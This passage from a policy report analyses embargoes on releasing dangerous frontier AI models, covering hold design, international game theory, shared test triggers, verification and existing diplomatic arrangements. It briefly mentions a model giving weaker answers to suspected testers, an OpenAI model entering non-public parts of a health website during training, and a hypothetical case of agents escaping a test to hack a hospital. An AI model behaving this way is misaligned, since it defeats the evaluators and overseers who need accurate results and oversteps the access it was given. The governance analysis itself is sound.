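| Hold | Planned length | Actual length | What set the clock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project Zero's deadline | 90 days | Usually 90 or less | A uniform rule that software makers cannot easily change |
| Spectre and Meltdown | 222 days | 216 days | Repairs by many companies, then a leak |
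| Bird-flu pause | 60 days | Just over a year | A guess, then governments' decisions |
| US funding pause | None | Over three years | The writing of a new policy |

The holds that ended near their planned date involved specific repairs, and people would have suffered if the repairs had run late. The two biological pauses depended on officials reaching agreement, and those officials lost little by taking longer. An AI embargo meant to "allow further study" would probably be more like the biological pauses.

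### How a hold should end

A fixed end date tells software makers when the danger will arrive and lets everyone plan. It also avoids the need for a decision under pressure. But the embargo then ends even if the repairs have failed. The incentives also differ from Project Zero's, because an AI developer gains when the embargo ends, whatever state the repairs are in. The developer therefore has little reason to help with repairs unless the end of the embargo depends on their result.

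Stated conditions give the developer that reason. They could require, for example, that users have installed patches for 80% of the serious flaws, or that skilled testers fail to get past the safeguards within a set number of hours. But a condition may turn out to be impossible to meet, or depend on people the developer cannot influence, such as a volunteer who has stopped answering email. If a condition is vague, the official who judges whether it is met can also extend the embargo indefinitely.

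If an embargo lapses automatically, the authority must act to extend it. This protects developers from an embargo that continues only because nobody reviewed it, but an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through, as could also happen under the FRONTIER bill. Renewals can also become routine. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress gave several new surveillance powers an end date in 2005. It later made most of them permanent and kept extending the others until 2020.

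In the invented example, ending the hold 36 days too early costs about $41 million more than ending it at the best time, while ending it 36 days too late costs about $26 million more. A small overrun is therefore slightly cheaper than stopping early, as long as no rival has caught up. But the loss from ending early is limited, because the worst case is no hold at all, while the loss from overrunning keeps growing. An embargo longer than about 192 days does more harm than immediate release.

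That supports combining the rules. The first order could run for about 60 days and end sooner if its conditions are met or an open-weight model reaches the same level. To renew it, the authority would have to show how far the exposure fell during the first period and what another period would achieve. If almost nothing was repaired, the case for renewal is weak, however dangerous the model still is, unless something has changed that will speed up the repairs. The July FRONTIER bill allows 135 days before a first renewal, which is close to the lower end of the estimates for hacking, so a renewal after that should require strong evidence that nobody has caught up.

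Open weights justify a different default. If a hold on API access lapses too soon, the government can impose another one, but a new hold is no use once the weights are public. The law could let API access go ahead automatically but require a written decision before the weights are released, with a deadline that a court can enforce. The hold on the weights should also end once another developer has published weights with the same dangerous ability.

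## What would countries have to agree on?

If the United States holds back a model for 60 days and a Chinese developer publishes the weights of an equally capable one on day 20, the last 40 days delay Americans' access to the model without protecting them. A government that expects this has little reason to hold back a release unless the other country will too.

Governments also fear falling behind. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by the intensity of the rivalry. A country that slows development while its rival continues therefore becomes less secure. An embargo on release reduces security much less, because the developer still has the model and can let the government use it. The country mostly loses sales and the work its people would have done with the model. Agreeing to delay releases should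 therefore be easier for countries than agreeing to pause training.

### A two-country example

Two countries, A and B, each have a dangerous model ready and can either hold or release it. The payoffs in this table are invented. A's payoff comes first, and higher is better.

| | B holds | B releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A releases | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by holding. If B releases, A gets 2 by releasing and 1 by holding. Releasing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both release and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each by holding.

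Now suppose the countries sign an agreement, and a country that releases during a hold suffers a penalty of 2 with probability p. If the other country holds, a breach is worth 4 − 2p on average and holding is worth 3. Holding is better when

**4 − 2p < 3, so p > 1/2**

If the other country releases, a country compares 2 − 2p with 1, which gives the same result. In general, to deter a breach, p has to exceed the gain from the breach divided by the penalty. If a country expected 5 instead of 4 from releasing alone, its gain would be 2, and a penalty of 2, even if it were certain to be imposed, would only make the country indifferent.

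B can impose the penalty itself, without a court. If A breaks the agreement and B responds by releasing its own model, A's payoff falls from 4 to 2. B would want to respond, because it gets 2 by releasing and only 1 by waiting. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the same logic to a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower six months behind. In that example, the chance of catching a secret advance in time needs to be only about 32%. The figure is lower because the payoffs are different, and Gan says that no evidence guides the national values behind them.

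Retaliation puts a second dangerous model on the market, and it deters only a country that expects the other to hold back its model. If each expects the other to release, both release. Racing also remains a stable outcome in Gan's game.

New frontier models arrive every few months, which helps countries cooperate. Suppose each hold is followed by another with probability d, and one breach ends cooperation for good. A country that always holds gets a payoff of 3 each time, while a country that cheats gets 4 once and 2 from then on. Holding is better if d is above one half, even without any other penalty. But the threat of losing future cooperation would not restrain a government that thinks the next model will decide the contest.

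### If both countries fear the harm

In the table, a country does best by releasing alone, which is doubtful if the model's victims would include its own people. Suppose fear of that harm lowers the payoff from releasing alone to 2.5. A now prefers to hold if B holds, by 3 to 2.5, but still prefers to release if B releases, by 2 to 1. It is then stable for both countries to hold, even without a penalty, but it is also stable for both to release.

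Each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If A thinks B will hold with probability q, holding is worth 1 + 2q to A and releasing is worth 2 + 0.5q, so A holds if q is above two thirds. If fear also lowers the payoff from both releasing to 1.5, the threshold falls to one half. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls this a trust dilemma and applies the same reasoning to a race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost everything. It concludes that countries could cooperate even if verification were far from perfect.

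*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also models superintelligence and finds four possible situations. If countries have little fear of losing control of it, both race. If they fear it more, they face the trust dilemma, and if they fear it even more, each pauses for its own sake. In the fourth, the leader pauses while the follower races, because the follower sees a chance to overtake. This matters for embargoes because a follower with few customers could gain a great deal by being the only seller.

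Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a pause currently looks limited. They argue that it is growing as people become more worried, although two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. Their model is about loss of control, but the harms that would trigger an embargo are smaller and less evenly shared. A country whose hospitals run old software has more to fear from an AI model that can hack than a country that has repaired its systems, so the first may face a trust dilemma while the second still gains by releasing alone.

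### A shared trigger and comparable tests

Countries would need to agree on a trigger, a measurable fact about a model that starts a hold. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first phase of training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but sees several drawbacks to using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later phase in which models learn skills such as programming, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in hacking ability, particularly if one had practised finding flaws, as GLM-5.3 did.

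A trigger based on the dangerous ability itself would be better, but few countries have defined one. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that governments tend to name the same kinds of test without agreeing on thresholds. Tests of human uplift appear only twice in its sample, in the EU code and a 2024 British document. The United States keeps its hacking benchmark classified, so other governments cannot apply it. A threshold may also go out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

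Two countries can agree on a threshold, test the same model honestly, and still reach different verdicts. Suppose the threshold is at least five successful attacks in ten attempts, and the model's true success rate is 40%. The model will reach the threshold in about 37% of tests, so two countries testing it separately will disagree about 46% of the time. With 100 attempts and a threshold of 50 successes, they will disagree only about 5% of the time. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's hardest network cost $168. At that price, 100 attempts would cost about $17,000, which is little to spend to avoid a diplomatic dispute.

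The countries would also have to agree on how much computing power and which tools the model can use in tests, and whether its safeguards are on. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that without standard methods, safety evidence is difficult to verify or reproduce. But if the countries publish the exact tasks, developers can train models for them. Each country could instead keep its own tasks secret and check that its tests are as hard as the others' by running them on older models that every country can use.

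### Accepting each other's results

If five countries each test a model for 30 days, one after another, the tests take 150 days, which is longer than the lower estimates of catch-up time for hacking. Mutual recognition, where countries accept each other's tests, avoids this delay. *Towards Adaptive AI Governance* (2025) describes agreements under which a system approved in one place could operate in another if it met a shared baseline. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that developers also will not want to give the same information repeatedly or go through several rounds of tests that produce the same evidence. It suggests that national AI safety institutes standardise tests by agreeing on the best steps for each and then putting those steps into domestic rules.

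Mutual recognition also lets a developer choose the most lenient tester. One remedy is to require a second country to confirm any clearance, while letting any member's finding of danger start a short hold everywhere. A government could abuse the power to start a hold to delay a foreign competitor, so the developer's home country should be able to repeat the test within days.

Many governments cannot yet produce results that others would trust. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), written mainly by Chinese researchers with foreign experts, assessed 24 countries. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for sharing reports of incidents and near misses. The assessment relies on public information, so it may miss arrangements that governments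 keep secret.

### When a hold starts and ends

A common end date favours whoever is behind. Suppose an American model is ready on 1 March, a Chinese one is ready on 1 May, and both are held until 1 May. Only the American developer is delayed, and it loses its whole two-month lead. If each model is instead held for 60 days from its own test, they come out on 30 April and 30 June. That keeps the order, but defenders may have finished their repairs by May, and China would reasonably question the need for the second hold.

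Countries would also have to agree on how the agreement could end and how a country could leave it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked at treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none sets specific criteria for ending the treaty altogether. They mainly cover withdrawal by a single country. For a limit on the computing power used in training, Finke recommends four months' notice, about the time taken by the fastest construction of a frontier data centre. Four months would also suit an embargo agreement, because a country that gave notice during a 60-day hold would still be bound until the hold ended.

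### Secret findings

Governments are often least willing to share the findings that matter most. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities involve information that could leak to the other side. A government that tells another about an unrepaired software flaw also gives that country's spies a way into computers that have the flaw.

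A useful message can leave out most of this. It could state that a model has crossed the trigger, in which area, and when the developer hopes to release it. The details of any flaws could go straight to the people who can fix them. Belfield also proposes that companies tell their home governments the expected dates of a training run. Companies may regard the dates as commercially sensitive, and will object more strongly if their government passes the dates to a country that hosts their competitors.

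### Open weights and foreign users

A ban on publishing weights during a hold would apply equally to every country, but China would give up more because many of its leading developers publish their weights, while the leading American ones mostly sell access. China would probably want something in return, such as help for its defenders. A penalty comes too late once the weights are public, so the countries should have to warn each other some days before any developer publishes weights above the trigger.

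The agreement should cover a developer's releases in every country. China's filing rules exclude models that a company offers only abroad, so an embargo that relied on those rules would let a Chinese developer sell a model abroad while delaying its release in China.

The countries also have to decide whose organisations qualify as trusted partners. If all the partners are American, a bank in Germany faces the same danger as an American bank without the means to prepare, and the German government has little reason to join. The agreement could reserve places for essential services in every member country. This is harder between rival countries, which could use their access to the model for attacks or distillation. They could exchange patches instead.

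### Breaches

Finke assumes, pessimistically, that the signatories could not shut down each other's AI development, and that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. In the two-country example, damage to a country's reputation would be a penalty of unknown size. The other signatories could respond more predictably by no longer recognising the offender's test results and by restricting sales of the model concerned. If these measures took effect automatically after a violation, p would be higher than if governments had to negotiate a response each time.

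For penalties to be automatic, countries would have to define a breach clearly, including whether it covers thieves publishing a model's weights or a company defying its own government. Penalizing countries in such cases would punish victims, but excusing them would let a government stage a theft to avoid the penalty. The agreement could waive the penalty for a country that lets the other members investigate, though few governments would want foreign investigators inside their leading AI company.

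### From a warning to a joint hold

At a minimum, countries would agree to warn each other before a dangerous model comes out. They would need a contact point, a rough trigger for warnings and a short list of facts to pass on. Every country would stay free to release, so none would have to accept foreign tests or punish others. Releasing would still be the better choice in the first table, but a warning would make a release less harmful by giving defenders abroad time to prepare. The United States and China took a step in this direction when they agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Warnings about models that have not yet caused an incident would go further.

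A joint decision to hold needs all the parts described above, and a voting rule. If one country could start a hold alone, it could block a rival's releases, but if every country whose developers would have to wait must agree, any of them could block the hold. Requiring the same agreement for each renewal would at least mean that a hold ends unless those countries agree to extend it.

Between these extremes, countries could share test results, tell each other their release dates, or hold models in parallel, with each government acting under its own law on the same evidence. Parallel holds would give much of the protection of a joint hold and let each government keep the final decision, but any country could end its hold early. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the US dialogue with China to develop guidelines and prepare verification measures, so that closer cooperation is possible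 if both countries later want it.

### What could outsiders verify?

Outsiders can check a release more easily than training or internal use, because a release has to reach people outside the company. Anyone can see whether a model is on sale or its weights are online. A foreign government can buy access and run the agreed tests. Because these measure ability, a developer could not get around them by renaming the model. In the two-country example, a breach by public release would almost certainly be detected, so p would depend mainly on whether governments respond.

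*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the limits of checking public products. These checks do not reveal secret uses, such as a hacking operation. A dishonest developer might recognise the testers and give them weaker answers, and a model's behaviour does not show how the developer trained it. A company could also quietly sell an embargoed model to a few customers, although each new customer would make the secret harder to keep.

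| Activity | What outsiders can check | What can stay hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release | Products on sale, published weights, test results | Private sales, weaker answers for suspected testers |
| Training | Large data centres, their chips and power use | What the chips are computing, undeclared data centres |
| Internal use | Mostly what the company shows them or its staff report | Small-scale use, most research |

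According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors verifying training would have to confirm four things: the declared models and their outputs come from the work the company describes, the test results are genuine, the company has accounted for all use of its known data centres, and it has no hidden ones. Evidence could come from hardware, such as security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. It could also come from whistleblowers, interviews with staff and spying, which need little new technology, but nobody knows how well these would work. Baker and colleagues expect that countries could get around the hardware methods until researchers make much more progress.

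Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical inspections can often substitute for missing technology. That requires countries to let inspectors in. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limits on development but acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its lead. Neither drawback applies to checking a public release.

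Internal use is the hardest to verify, even for evaluators the developer has invited. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. A rival government's inspectors would probably see much less than METR did.

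Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its actions and how the company divides its computing power. Outsiders could compare these figures over time, but would need access to check them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants every frontier developer to follow Anthropic in hosting outside evaluators, much as some banks have government supervisors on site. Evaluators could report to their own government, which would vouch for the company to other countries, but a rival country may not believe that government.

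*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how governments might police research itself. It notes that the search for violations is narrower because testing ideas takes computing power and few people can now advance the frontier. The paper also predicts that AI will take over much of the research, which would leave fewer human witnesses.

A longer pause also makes training harder to verify. In Gan's example, computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a follower that cheats at the start needs 12 months to catch up, but one that cheats two years later needs only 5.7 months. Governments would have to detect cheating sooner and spend more on monitoring. After about 19 months, the agreement would no longer be worth its cost. A 60-day hold on a release would end long before then.

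### A few countries or all of them?

Very few countries host developers that could break a hold on a frontier model, which is the best reason to start with those countries. A small group can also decide faster and is more likely to agree. If a hold needs everyone's consent and each country consents 95% of the time, independently of the others, two countries will agree about 90% of the time and twenty only about 36%. Twenty countries would also have 190 pairwise relationships of mutual recognition to settle, compared with one for two countries.

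The first countries to agree should include those with the most capable developers, even if they are rivals. For most dangers, that means at least the United States and China, because a hold that covers only democracies is useful only until a Chinese developer catches up. Amodei instead suggests that companies in democracies coordinate first, with government support, and that democratic governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Democracies may trust each other's institutes and courts more than those of authoritarian countries.

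There are good reasons to object to a small club. Its decisions would affect people everywhere, including those in countries whose hospitals and banks are least prepared. If two leading AI powers jointly decide when the world may buy a product, they could also use the arrangement to protect their own companies. Developers might move to a country outside the club, and Finke warns that a non-member could buy enough chips to catch up. A small club's penalties would also be weaker, because a developer shut out of two markets could still sell in all the others.

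The Montreal Protocol, a treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, began in 1987 with a few dozen signatories. It restricted trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which gave them a reason to join, and eventually every country did. The comparison is imperfect because anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them across a border in hours, while chemical factories are hard to hide and customs officers can stop a shipment.

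Different parts of an agreement could still have different members. The countries that host the leading developers could decide on holds, while the other members would receive warnings, get places for their essential services and help enforce the sales restrictions. Those other members would benefit from a hold they did not vote for, and a developer that broke it would lose many more customers. They should receive only the general warning and the expected release date, because a detailed finding sent to more than a hundred governments would probably leak.

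## What coordination exists, and who would join?

No existing arrangement could make one country hold back a model because another had found it dangerous. Some could be used to share test results or parts of a threat model, mostly between countries that already trust each other. The United States and China agreed in 2026 to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither promised to delay a release.

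### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, with thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This amounts to a conditional hold, and companies from the United States, China, France, South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates accepted it.

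METR's 2025 comparison of safety frameworks covers 12 of the 20 signatories. The eight it leaves out include Mistral, Samsung and three Chinese companies. One of the Chinese companies, Z.ai, co-wrote a framework for open-weight models in 2026, more than a year after the deadline. The frameworks' thresholds are a bigger weakness. Stelling and colleagues gave most of the companies they assessed low scores for numerical thresholds, so it is hard to tell when a company would have broken its commitments. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the leading Chinese developers, never signed.

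Under the commitments, companies should also give trusted bodies, including their home governments, details that can't be made public. This could get a threat model from a company to a government, but not beyond it.

In Seoul, 27 countries and the EU made their own promise to work on shared thresholds for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Paris statement contained no thresholds, so countries still lack the common trigger they would need for a joint hold.

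### The network of testing institutes

Nine countries and the EU launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. The members include the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore, but not China. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from the network's name, changing it to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

Their joint tests have focused more on testing methods than on any particular model. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 to see whether they would get the same results. Later exercises covered several languages, and one in July 2025 tested whether AI agents would leak data, help with fraud or carry out cyberattacks. This work is slow, but countries can't accept each other's test results without it.

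The American and British institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release in late 2024. In July 2026 they assessed Kimi K3 together, without needing an invitation from its Chinese developer. Their joint work is the closest thing to a working channel for sharing threat models. But they need a developer's consent to test a model before release, and neither institute can order anyone to delay a release.

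### The OECD reports and the UN panel

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. Since February 2025, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has collected and published companies' answers to a questionnaire about how they follow the code. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI and Japanese telephone companies. The OECD does not check the answers, which describe a company's general practices and don't have to appear before a particular release.

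In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue between governments. The panel's 40 members summarise published evidence but do not recommend policies, and their work does not cover military uses. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

| Arrangement | Is China in it? | Could it carry a threat model today? | What it lacks for a hold |
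| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seoul commitments | Three Chinese companies signed | Only from a company to its own government | Common thresholds and anyone to enforce them |
| Network of institutes | No | Yes, between members, if the developer agrees | Legal power, which only the EU has over general-purpose models |
| OECD reports | No Chinese company in the first round | Only as a public summary | Checks on the answers, and a link to particular releases |
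| UN panel and dialogue | Yes | No | Any role in decisions about single models |

The signatories have also changed from one text to the next. China signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, did not sign the Seoul ministerial statement in 2024, and signed in Paris in 2025, when the United States and Britain refused. None of these texts was binding. The Seoul statement contained the promise on thresholds, which suggests that a useful compact would be much harder to agree on than a vague one.

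### Britain's plan for 2027

Britain holds the 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States, China and the EU. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the group to agree on a "Manchester Compact", based on the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

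- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The guardrails on openness and independent checks could easily include a threat model, but none of the four guardrails mentions delaying a release. Britain's own advisers at AISI have nonetheless given a reason to delay. They said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and nobody can reliably show they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

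Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). But his government wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026). Without such a law, Britain would be asking other countries to accept duties that it does not yet impose on developers at home, including Google DeepMind in London.

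In September 2026, G20 ministers meeting in North Carolina adopted *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which call on members to "develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty". According to MeriTalk, the principles favour existing rules for particular industries over new requirements. They do allow for international discussions. To get the compact agreed, Britain would have to persuade the same governments to go well beyond a text they had adopted only months earlier.

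The presidency lasts a year. At the current catch-up time for hacking, a dangerous capability could spread two or three times over before leaders sign anything. The new international standards may be the most useful part of what Burnham has announced, though they are the least prominent. AISI is due to publish details of them before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December, and other institutes could start using them without waiting for a compact.

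### The European and American positions

The EU has already turned its position into law. The AI Act's stated purpose includes promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, and its rules apply to any company that sells a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The Act also allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries if they have an agreement that protects it, so the Commission could pass a company's threat model to Britain or Japan under such an agreement. But the Commission can restrict a model only within the EU, so it could not impose a hold elsewhere.

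President Trump prefers to leave safety to American companies and his own administration. He praised the "tremendous self-policing" in the September accord, which Basu describes as a deliberately light-touch, one-page pact. He said in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

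Even so, his administration is the only government known to have delayed a frontier model's release over hacking risk. It evidently accepts such delays as long as no other country has a say in them.

A foreign regulator could not read the American rules and would not have known whom to contact about them, so even a friendly government would struggle to align its own rules with them. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, describes the meeting on 4 August at which officials went through the voluntary testing framework with more than a dozen companies. Only those companies learned the details. The White House had not put any one department or official in charge, so the treasury secretary, the commerce secretary and the national cyber director were leading the work together.

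### Talks between the United States and China

The US and China have moved quickly by diplomatic standards. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from criminals and other non-state actors (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). China then announced a dialogue between the governments. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that Washington had issued no similar statement.

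It did so in September, after the first round of talks and a summit in Washington. Both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their almost identical statements side by side. The main difference is that the American statement calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, while the Chinese one calls it AI. The difference in terms may be harmless, but the two sides will eventually need to agree on which systems the channel covers.

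On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This is the closest link to release decisions, but China's public summary did not list the topic, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither government has said who will staff the channel, which incidents they must report or what should follow an alert.

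Those gaps could themselves be dangerous. Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as quoted by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, a prompt call might prevent retaliation, but only if an official knew that this counted as an incident and had permission to make the call.

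A channel between two countries also leaves out every other country. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics website in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia belongs to the network of institutes, but the network was built to compare tests and has no incident hotline.

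The Shenzhen meeting in November produced one concrete result on AI. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use the technology (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails", but Bessent's account does not mention one. Both countries give up little by accepting the military principle, and neither can easily check whether the other follows it.

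In the same interview, Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Days earlier, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The White House is asking China for warnings about its models while trying to slow their development, so Chinese officials have reason to wonder how the White House would use the warnings.

### How China sees delay

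Xi's public position is more favourable to cooperation than Trump's. In Shenzhen he called for China and the US to work together on safety and keep AI under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). In May the Chinese foreign ministry said the two countries should promote AI's development and improve its governance (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Neither the May statement nor the September one mentions holding back a model. China already makes domestic services wait for official approval, so its companies would find a delay before release familiar, though a delay on foreign advice would be new to them.

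Chinese scholars have been more direct. In June, researchers at Fudan University gave three practical reasons why Anthropic's call for a joint slowdown would fail. Anthropic wanted the leading laboratories to slow down or pause development together if they could verify each other's compliance. The researchers argued that companies can train models secretly in private data centres, that several generations of models would appear while governments negotiated, and that thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups would remain outside any deal.

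The objections about secrecy and numbers are much weaker against an embargo on release, which is easy to observe and would bind only a handful of developers. The objection about speed still applies, so countries have a reason to agree on the procedure before a dangerous model exists.

The Fudan researchers' political objection is harder to answer. They wrote that no state is inclined to restrict its own capabilities voluntarily, and that a pause led by companies could become a tool in the rivalry between states. They pointed to reports that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos and that Anthropic had sent engineers to help the agency design offensive cyber operations. A Chinese official may see an American embargo with trusted partners as a period when American spies can use the model before Chinese defenders get it. An agreement would have to address this, perhaps by limiting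 what intelligence agencies may do with a model during an embargo, although China would have almost no way to check that they complied.

The same university's scholars do not oppose cooperation in general. After the May summit, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for work with the United States on AI "promising". In *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), the university had asked whether the two governments could move from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation. By December the governments had a procedure in place but had cooperated very little.

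### What allies learned in June

The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline applied equally to a German bank and a Chinese intelligence service, and American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5.

According to the Fudan researchers, the foreign partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency. The order did not name Mythos Preview, the model these partners had access to, but it showed them that they could lose an American model overnight without being told why. A cautious ministry would respond by keeping a second supplier. It can't lose access to an open-weight model it has already downloaded, and the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese.

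Chinese institutions noticed the order, and the Fudan commentary ends by joking that Trump and his commerce secretary had perhaps read Anthropic's call for a pause closely and decided to act on it. Asia Times reports a consensus among Chinese commentators that more American curbs will only push China's companies towards self-sufficiency. It also reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly poorer ones, at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July, five weeks after the order. The order probably did not cause these partnerships, since they take longer than that to arrange. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes China as trying to win over the rest of the world with open-source AI.

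The June order set a bad example for an embargo agreement. Allies are more likely to support American holds if the United States gives them advance notice, a written reason and places among the trusted partners for their own essential services. It could offer all of this without China's agreement.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Governments already have a way to control dual-use technology together without a treaty. The Wassenaar Arrangement began in 1996, and its 42 member states agree by consensus on lists of weapons and dual-use goods. Each state then writes the lists into its own export law and decides on each licence itself, with no court or penalties under the arrangement.

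The members influence each other mainly by sharing information. A state that refuses a licence for a sensitive item tells the other members. Another member can still approve essentially the same sale, but if it does so within three years, it has to notify the rest, preferably within 30 days.

In December 2013 the members extended the lists to cover tools for making and controlling "intrusion software", in an effort to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. The term meant, roughly, code that evades detection or defeats a computer's protections to take data or change how a program runs. Security researchers routinely write such code to prove that a flaw is real. Under a strict reading, a researcher might have needed an export licence to report a flaw to a software maker abroad.

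When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in 2015, it received more than 260 comments, most of them critical, and withdrew the proposal. HP stopped sponsoring a hacking contest in Japan that year because of the legal uncertainty. In December 2017, the members added exemptions for coordinated disclosure and for responding to attacks. Katie Moussouris, who later criticised the order against Fable 5, helped the American delegation negotiate them. The US rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

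The control had some effect. Italy withdrew the general export licence of the spyware company Hacking Team in 2016. But the spyware trade continued, partly through companies in countries outside the arrangement.

A similar control on AI models would probably repeat the problem with definitions, since defenders and attackers often make the same requests. It would probably also miss open-weight models, the releases that matter most, because Wassenaar controls generally exempt software that anyone may obtain and pass on. The United States also exempted published weights when it introduced export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models in January 2025. It dropped the rule four months later.

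The membership is wrong for this purpose too. China does not belong to the arrangement, and Russia, as a member, can block any change to the lists.

The duty to notify is worth copying, and it needs no treaty or list of forbidden software. A government that holds back a model would tell the others which dangerous ability it had found. A government about to allow the release of a model with the same ability would tell the others beforehand, rather than up to 30 days afterwards.

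### What could happen soon

Several steps could go ahead without China. The network's members could adopt a common template for threat models, perhaps based on the standards AISI is about to publish. The EU could sign confidentiality agreements with Britain, Japan and others, so that regulators could read the same documents. A few institutes could start accepting each other's tests. If the whole G20 will not agree to Britain's compact, Britain could open it to willing countries, as the hosts did in Seoul.

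A short hold on an American model may not require China's cooperation either. If the model is four months ahead in hacking, the United States can hold it for 60 days and still release it before a Chinese developer is likely to catch up. Chinese cooperation matters when the lead is smaller, when repairs take longer than the lead, or when a Chinese developer reaches the capability first. The allies need American cooperation in every case, because the companies they would want to delay are mostly American.

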